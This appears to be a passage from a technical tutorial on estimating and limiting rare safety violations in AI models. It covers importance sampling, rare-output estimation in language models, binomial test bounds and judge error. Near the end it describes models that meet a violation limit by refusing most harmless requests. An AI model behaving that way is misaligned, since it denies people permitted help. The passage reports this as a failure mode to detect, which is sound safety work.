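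The last step fits the proposal to the outcomes above the cut-off, weighted to represent the original distribution. Applied to the running example, with a normal proposal whose variance stays at 1, the method needs three rounds:

| Round | Average positioning error under the proposal | Runs that break the rule | Cut-off margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | −1.81 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 9% | −0.05 |
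| 3 | 3.32 | 59% | 0 |

The average error reaches 3.37 in the third round and stays there. At 1,000 runs per round, the search takes 3,000 runs, far fewer than the 100,000 that ordinary sampling needs for one accurate gradient. But the policy changes during training, so the program has to keep updating the proposal.

The method relies on the margin because, with only yes-or-no verdicts, all the safe outcomes tie and the cut-off can't rise gradually. The method also moves towards whichever violations have near misses leading up to them, so it would find the large positioning errors and miss the camera failure. If it fits the variance as well as the average, the proposal can become too narrow. Lorek and colleagues therefore first search for the violating region without weights, then refit with weights while keeping the variance above the safe minimum.

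*Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) instead describes collecting data with a policy chosen to minimise the variance of the gradient itself, which is more directly useful for training.

### Leaving out samples that contribute nothing

Discarding a group of samples whose gradients average to zero can also reduce noise. Liu and Feng prove that the estimate stays unbiased if the program still divides by the number of samples drawn, not the number kept.

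How much this helps depends on why the average is zero. If every sample in the group has a gradient of exactly zero, leaving the group out saves computation but doesn't change the estimate. Leaving it out reduces noise when the individual gradients are large and cancel only on average. For example, in a run of 1,000 steps, only the last 20 actions might affect whether the robot crashes. The score-function estimator for a crash adds up the gradients of all 1,000 log-probabilities, and the first 980 contribute only noise. Dropping them cuts the mean squared size of the gradient about fiftyfold if every step is equally noisy.

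Dropping the early steps biases the gradient if they include a decision that contributed to the violation, such as the robot choosing a speed at step 300 that made the crash unavoidable. Dropping steps also creates no new violations, so it complements importance sampling but can't replace it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model fails and trains on them. It resembles importance sampling without the weights. Let $P(x)$ be how often input $x$ occurs in normal use, $Q(x)$ how often the search produces it, and $p_\theta(x)$ the model's violation rate on it. Importance sampling lowers $\sum_x P(x)\,p_\theta(x)$, the original violation rate, whereas adversarial training lowers

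$$\sum_x Q(x)\,p_\theta(x).$$

An update can improve one of these objectives while worsening the other. Suppose 1% of requests are type A and one in a million is type B, but the search finds both types equally often. An update raises the violation rate on type A from 5% to 6% and lowers the rate on type B from 50% to zero. The adversarial objective falls from 0.275 to 0.03, while the violation rate in normal use rises from about 0.0005 to 0.0006. The weights would have prevented this by making a type A request count 10,000 times as much as a type B request.

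There is still a good case for dropping the weights. Wu and Hilton note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that rare inputs can become much more common after deployment, especially when people look for them deliberately. If type B turns out to be a working jailbreak, its past frequency is a poor predictor of how often it will appear. The drawback is that a low adversarial loss doesn't imply a violation rate below the limit under any particular pattern of use.

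*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) keeps the importance weights during adversarial training of reinforcement-learning policies and reports that they can collapse to zero or grow very large. It strengthens the attacks gradually, uses weighted estimators that are slightly biased but much less noisy, and in some versions caps the weights. A cap makes the estimated violation rate too low because it shrinks the contribution of violations that the proposal distribution rarely draws.

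### Learning where failures are from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind show how much sampling a good proposal can save. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so an evaluation as long as training would have contained about three falls, too few to learn which starting positions are dangerous.

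Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, and the training records included those falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on these records to predict the probability $f(x)$ of a fall from starting position $x$. The network also received the stage of training as an input, so it could account for the agent's improvement.

To find a failure, they sampled many starting positions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. For the humanoid, the median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33, with a typical reduction of 3,100-fold. In a driving simulator, where crashes were more common, the median dropped from 1,000 to 5, with a typical reduction of 198-fold.

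Estimating the failure rate calls for a broader proposal. A starting position doesn't determine whether the agent falls, because other randomness also plays a part. The mean squared estimate is therefore $\sum_x P(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$, which is lowest when

$$q(x)\propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

If one position leads to a fall 100 times as often as another, the best proposal raises its relative frequency only tenfold. The proposal depends only on the relative values of $f$, so it stays the same if the predictor overstates every risk by the same factor. A predictor trained on clumsy agents can therefore still work for a skilled one.

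This works only if the final agent fails in the same situations as its predecessors, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Safety training could break that assumption, because it removes the failures already found and may leave different ones.

### Rare harmful answers from language models

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), who estimate the probability that a model's answer to a fixed prompt is harmful in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample answers from a proposal, a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often but stays close to the original. They choose this copy from a family of candidates with a version of the cross-entropy method. A judge scores each answer, and each score is weighted by the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability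 under the modified one.

The copy has to stay close to the original because an answer's weight is the product of its per-token ratios. If the copy makes each token of a 300-token harmful answer only 3% more likely on average, the answer's weight is about 0.0001.

The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate harm probabilities near 0.0001. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful one 95% of the time. The comparison with direct sampling is weaker for the rarest cases, though, because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, which would contain an average of one harmful answer at a rate of 0.0001. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

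Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording shifted these probabilities by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be far off for the same request worded differently.

They use the method to measure models, not to train them. In principle, one could also use the weighted answers to estimate the gradient of the violation rate, with the formula at the start of this section. That would require keeping the proposal distribution close to a model that changes at every step, and showing that the gradient estimate is as accurate as the probability estimate.

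### Calculating the probability of the worst case

Importance sampling has to produce violations, and inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Other methods estimate the probability of a violation without producing one.

Large-deviation methods rest on the observation that when something very unlikely happens, it usually happens in roughly the least unlikely way. Tong, Subramanyam and Rao (2024), in *Optimization under rare chance constraints*, turn this into a constraint that an ordinary solver can handle. They first find the most likely value of the noise that breaks the rule. For noise from a standard normal distribution, this is the violating point nearest to the origin. If its distance is $r$, the violation rate is roughly

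$$\Phi(-r)\times(\text{a correction for how the boundary curves}).$$

In the running example, the nearest violating error is 3.09 and the boundary doesn't curve, so the formula gives the exact violation probability, 0.001. Differentiating it gives 0.0034. Neither step requires sampling, and the amount of computation doesn't grow as the limit gets stricter. Tong and colleagues used the formula to design a structural column and to control the temperature of a heated region, with limits as low as one in a million.

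The method requires a formula for the noise distribution (Tong and colleagues use normal distributions and mixtures of them), a smooth margin, and a single point that dominates the risk. If the robot were equally likely to back into a wall 3.09 units behind it, the single-point formula would give half the true rate. A language model's sampled tokens don't meet the first two requirements.

### Extrapolating from a model's activations

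Wu and Hilton looked for an estimate that works with a neural network's internal activations. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and fed them random text from eight kinds of distribution. The rare event was the model giving one particular token as its top prediction, which had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few to expect a single example by ordinary sampling.

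Wu and Hilton's main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, estimates how often violations occur by recombining parts of ordinary runs. Suppose the robot's positioning error is the sum of two independent parts, wheel slip and sensor error, with equal spreads. A thousand runs give a thousand values of each part, which can be combined into a million pairs, and about 1,000 of those pairs add up to a violation. The resulting estimate has a typical error of about 33%, compared with 100% for counting violations in the original runs. For a language model, the method splits each activation vector just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts and counts how many of the recombined vectors would produce the rare token.

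Recombining runs assumes that their parts are independent. Lack of correlation isn't enough, because uncorrelated parts can still be large at the same time. For example, if ice makes both wheel slip and sensor error more extreme, recombining runs from icy and dry days gives the wrong answer.

Wu and Hilton compared this method with importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the token. Importance sampling did best, Quadratic Logit Decomposition came second, and fitting a normal distribution to the model's output scores was barely better than guessing a constant. They remain interested in extrapolation because it needs no example of the event. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Training a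 model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which can't work if the search never finds a failure. Training it to lower an extrapolated estimate might still work in that case, but Wu and Hilton didn't try this.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison and found problems that the original scoring had partly hidden. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without that adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because their searches found no example. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

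Parulekar and Liu's own method, multilevel splitting, expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. It generates activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the selection and copying. If it keeps a tenth of the vectors each round and the token appears after seven rounds, the token's probability is about $0.1^7$. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination but varied more from token to token.

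The ranking depended on how each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, recombination did best because it tended to overestimate. For training, estimates of zero may matter more than either kind of bias. If an estimator overstates the violation rate by a constant factor, its gradient still points in the right direction, but a search that finds no violation supplies no gradient.

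### Training a model so that its worst cases are predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum put an extrapolated estimate into a training loss. They give each input a risk score for how close the model comes to failing on it, then fit a straight line to the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. If the highest score rises by 2 with every tenfold increase in the number of inputs, the predicted highest score for a million inputs is 6 above that for 1,000. The prediction changes smoothly with the scores, so a program can differentiate it.

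The line fails when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacks. On toxic user prompts, it underestimated the risk that an answer would begin with an offensive word for all eleven language models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make the prediction accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs, fit the line on a small part, test it on the large remainder, and use the test error as the loss. They also block any gradient that would raise an input's risk.

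In a test where a language model had to keep a password secret, this loss cut the squared error on new inputs about 60-fold. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. In a small simulated world with rare traps, it cut the error 14-fold. The loss allows much smaller evaluations of the finished model, but it doesn't enforce a violation limit, and the training inputs must still include the rare kind of failure.

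### Following a distribution through a network

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has a method called cumulant propagation that doesn't run any inputs through the network (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, and the second gives the variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero.

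The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and updates them layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes them by a known formula. The method approximates the nonlinear step that follows with a series cut off after a chosen number of terms. At the output, it estimates the average loss, or the probability that an output exceeds a threshold, as a differentiable function of the weights.

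Higher cumulants matter most for rare events. A normally distributed output with mean 0 and variance 1 has a 0.0010 chance of exceeding 3.09. If the distribution has the same mean and variance but is slightly lopsided, with a third cumulant of 0.1, that chance rises to about 0.0015.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, random weights and normally distributed inputs. They gave it about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Sampling with that budget can't resolve probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. For probabilities 100 times smaller, about 2 in a million, the method's relative error was under 30%. Counting violations would take about 6 million samples to match that accuracy. The method outperformed the alternatives until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

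These figures count arithmetic operations. The current code spends most of its running time on minor steps that add little to that count, though Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this. Depth is a harder problem, because their most detailed version did worse than sampling at estimating average outputs with eight hidden layers.

They hope to use such estimates to train networks against dangerous events that never occur in the training data. An estimate calculated from the weights would supply a gradient even for those events. So far, they have accurately estimated the probability of rare events only in random networks, and have not trained any network to make a rare event less likely.

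Wu and colleagues ran only one training experiment, and it involved no rare events. They trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, using the gradient of the calculated loss. The network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than it did with ordinary sampling and a similar amount of computation per step. This is probably because training makes the weights less random, and the method has good guarantees only for random weights. Wu and colleagues propose splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave the details to future work. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, which exists for board games and simulated physics but not for the prompts people send to a chatbot.

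## Checking the true violation rate

After training, the designer has to check the model against the original yes-or-no rule, because the average surrogate loss can be far above or below the violation rate.

Checking the true violation rate means fixing the model's parameters, drawing fresh cases from the situations the limit covers, and counting violations. The system prompt, sampling method, and everything else should match deployment, because the same parameters can give very different violation rates in different settings.

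### How many trials it takes

Suppose $N$ independent trials produce $k$ violations. The exact binomial bound is the rate $p_U$ at which a count of $k$ or lower has probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{N-i}=\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, 0.05 for 95% confidence. If the true rate were above $p_U$, a count this low would occur less than 5% of the time. With no violations, the equation reduces to $(1-p_U)^N=\delta$, so

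$$p_U=1-\delta^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, so if $N$ independent trials produce no violations, the violation rate is below about $3/N$. Medical researchers use this bound, called the rule of three, when a study finds no side effects. For 3,000 trials without a violation, the exact bound is 0.000998, just under the rule's estimate of 0.001. At 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/N$.

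The table shows how many trials it takes to support each limit at 95% confidence.

| Limit | Trials needed with no violations | Trials needed with two violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,294 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 6.3 million |

A good model is more likely to pass the longer test, which allows two violations. A model whose true rate is a tenth of the limit passes the zero-violation test 74% of the time and the two-violation test 97% of the time. At half the limit, the chances fall to 22% and 39%, so a model trained to just below the limit will usually fail either test.

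The tester has to choose the test before seeing any results. Suppose the plan is to run 2,995 trials and pass the model only if there are no violations, but after a violation the tester extends the run to 6,294 trials and accepts up to two violations in total. A model with a true violation rate of 0.001 then passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

A simulator may be able to run three million trials, but people can't grade that many answers. Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed, although the binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted trials.

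*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If 300 of the 3,000 test prompts are in Turkish and none leads to a violation, the bound for Turkish is 0.01, ten times the bound for all the prompts.

### Reused tests and repeated prompts

A test set loses value when the designer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 saved models all have a true violation rate of 0.001, and each takes a separate 2,995-trial test. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The designer can correct for this by dividing the error allowance $\delta$ by the number of models. By Boole's inequality, the chance of any wrong approval is at most the sum of the individual chances, even if all the models take the same test. With $\delta=0.05/20$, a model needs about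 6,000 trials without a violation, only twice as many as before.

That correction assumes the designer fixed the list of models before testing. It doesn't help if the designer adds the test's failures to the training data. The next model then needs a new test set, because it may avoid those particular failures and still produce similar ones.

Sampling several answers per prompt causes a different error. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always leads to a violation and the rest never do. A test with 3,000 separate prompts misses the problem 5% of the time. A test with ten answers to each of 300 prompts misses it 74% of the time, because extra answers to the same prompt add little information. Treating each prompt as a single trial gives a valid upper bound on the violation rate, here 0.01 instead of 0.001. The same applies to prompts written from one template and to steps within one robot run.

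The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. If users later rephrase their requests to get around the model's refusals, the old count doesn't apply to the new requests.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A count of violations is only as accurate as the judge that identifies them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study's researchers looked for harm before trusting a result of zero.

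Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and an automated judge catches 80% of harmful answers but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If $p$ is the true violation rate, the share of answers it flags is

$$0.8\,p+0.005\,(1-p).$$

| True violation rate | Share flagged | Expected flags in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.58% | 58 |
| 0.2% | 0.66% | 66 |

If a checker wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model appears to exceed a 0.1% limit fivefold. In a test of 10,000 answers, subtracting the 50 expected false alarms doesn't help much, because the number of flags typically varies by about 7 or 8 between tests, and a model at the limit would produce only about 8 more flags than a perfectly safe one. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way requires about 92,000 answers, even if the tester knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If that rate were actually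 0.58% instead of 0.5%, a perfectly safe model would look like one at the limit.

People can remove most of the false alarms by reading the 50 or 60 flagged answers. Missed violations are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of unflagged answers. To show at 95% confidence that misses add less than 0.0005 to the violation rate, people would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find none harmful.

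Testing the judge on known violations takes less effort, but the judge may do worse on new ones, especially when it also supplied the training signal.

### HC-RLHF: accepting a model only if it passes

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, makes a held-out test part of the training algorithm. It has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
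2. Train the model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average harm cost below a threshold $\tau$.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost over the safety set. Return the model if the bound is at most $\tau$, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

With $m$ safety prompts, average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the bound comes from Student's t-test:

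$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of the t-distribution. The researchers used 4,000 safety prompts and $\delta=0.1$, so the bound exceeds the average by only 2% of a standard deviation. During training, they add a much larger allowance, about half a standard deviation for batches of 128 answers. The extra caution makes the model more likely to pass the final test, and it also allows for the many comparisons that training makes on the same data.

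The method guarantees that the chance of returning a model with a true average cost above $\tau$ is at most $\delta$. The algorithm can return such a model only if the upper bound it computes is below the true average, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ when the bound is valid.

If every model that training produced were slightly too harmful, up to 10% of them would pass the check, and all of those would be unsafe. The check therefore does not guarantee that 90% of the returned models are safe.

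In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, every model passed the test, and all of them met the threshold on a larger held-out dataset. Thirty successes support a failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence by the exact bound, which just meets the 10% target. But the trials resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. The test also never rejected a model, so the trials don't show how well it catches models that don't meet the threshold.

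A second experiment ran each method once at five thresholds. Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost without a confidence margin, met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five. The pessimistic training may be the main reason, because the final test accepts or rejects a model but doesn't improve it.

The guarantee assumes that the safety prompts are independent and resemble those in deployment, and that the sample average is normally distributed. It also applies to the average of a learned cost, not the violation rate, so a model can pass and still break the rule too often.

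Replacing the cost with the violation indicator would fix that mismatch but break the t-test's normality assumption when violations are rare. With 4,000 trials and a limit of 0.001, a model passes the t-test if it has at most two violations. A model with a true rate of 0.001 has two or fewer 24% of the time, so the real chance of error is more than twice the intended 10%. The exact binomial bound allows at most one violation, and the same model would pass 9% of the time.

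The paper also gives Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality. But at this sample size, it adds 0.017 to the measured rate, so it can't show that the true rate is within a limit of 0.001, even if no violations are observed. Showing that with Hoeffding's inequality would take more than a million trials. For a yes-or-no rule, the exact binomial bound is better.

### Conservative testing

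*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks safety when the model is used instead of at the end of training. The model proposes several actions or answers, and a second network, the safety classifier, labels each one safe or unsafe. The system then chooses among the candidates whose estimated chance of a violation is within the limit. If there are none, it takes a default action, such as braking or refusing.

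The estimate comes from a set of labelled examples. Let $a$ be the share of unsafe examples that the classifier wrongly passes, $b$ the share of safe examples that it passes, and $\pi$ the share of unsafe cases expected in use, which the user has to supply. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{a\pi}{a\pi+b(1-\pi)}.$$

Kim and colleagues measure the classifier's errors on the same examples they train it on, so the measured errors are likely too low. Conservative testing compensates by allowing each of the classifier's raw outputs to move by up to $\xi$. An unsafe example counts as passed in the numerator if any such move would make it pass, while an example counts as passed in the denominator only if it would still pass after every such move.

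Suppose there are 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe examples, and $\pi=0.1$. The classifier passes 1 unsafe example and 900 safe ones, which gives an estimated risk of 0.00012. After allowing for $\xi$, 5 unsafe examples could pass, while only 850 safe examples and no unsafe ones are certain to. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{0.005\times0.1}{0+0.85\times0.9}=0.00065,$$

about five times higher. It also depends heavily on the user's assumption about how common unsafe cases are. With $\pi=0.5$ instead of 0.1, it rises to 0.0059, well above a limit of 0.001.

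Kim and colleagues prove that this estimate is never too low under two main conditions. The examples must cover the possible inputs densely enough, and the classifier's output must change by at most $\xi$ between nearby inputs. The first condition is hard to meet for complex inputs. To get both kinds of classifier error below $\alpha$, their bound on the number of examples grows as $\alpha^{-2n}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions. Halving $\alpha$ multiplies the bound by 4 with one dimension and by about a million with ten. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the $\xi$ in their experiments may be smaller than the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't certify those systems.

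The experiments are better evidence. In a simulated navigation task with hazards, Kim and colleagues used 10 million labelled examples, then ran the trained robot for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 actions each. It collided 3 times, whereas a standard multiplier method with similar reward collided 1,000 to 3,000 times. If the three collisions fell in different episodes, the exact upper bound on the collision rate is 0.0008 per episode at 95% confidence. The researchers tested ten risk thresholds, and correcting for the choice among them raises the bound to 0.0011, which still leaves a very large improvement over the standard method.

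The evidence for language models is weaker. A small model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the classifier filtered them. The measured share of unsafe answers stayed below the chosen thresholds, but the same cost model supplied both the classifier's training labels and the final verdicts. Any harmful answer that the cost model misses is therefore not counted as unsafe in the results. A simpler filter, trained by ordinary classification without conservative testing, did about as well.

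### Finding the cause of a bad result

Comparing the violation count with the training records often shows which step went wrong.

| Observation | Likely cause | What to check | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate falls but the violation count doesn't | The margin ranks cases wrongly, or the width is too large | Whether near misses score above clearly safe cases, and whether the gradient changes direction at half the width | The margin first, then the width |
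| The safety gradient is zero in most batches | Violations are too rare, or the width is too small | How many outcomes per batch fall within the surrogate's band | The width, or importance sampling if there are few near misses |
| The measured rate jumps between seeds | The test is too small, or the multiplier drifts during training | Whether repeated tests of one model vary as much as tests of different seeds | The number of trials first, then the multiplier's step size |
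| Safety improves because the model stopped doing the task | The safety weight is too high, or no policy within reach is both safe and useful | Task success, refusals and default actions | The safety weight first, then the task or the limit |

Violation counts often differ between seeds by chance. If every seed has a true violation rate of 0.001, a test of 3,000 trials finds between 0 and 6 violations 97% of the time. Counts of 0, 2 and 5 from three seeds are therefore no reason to change the training, but a count of 25 in place of the 5 would be.

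A model that has stopped doing its task can still have a low violation rate. Chittepu and colleagues note that training language models to be less harmful can make them refuse more requests. If a model refuses 90% of requests and gives harmful answers to 1% of the rest, its violation rate across all requests is 0.001, which meets the limit. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their robot tests by excluding default actions from both the violation count and the total. For a language model, the designer should also count refusals of harmless requests separately, because refusing a harmful request is often the right response.
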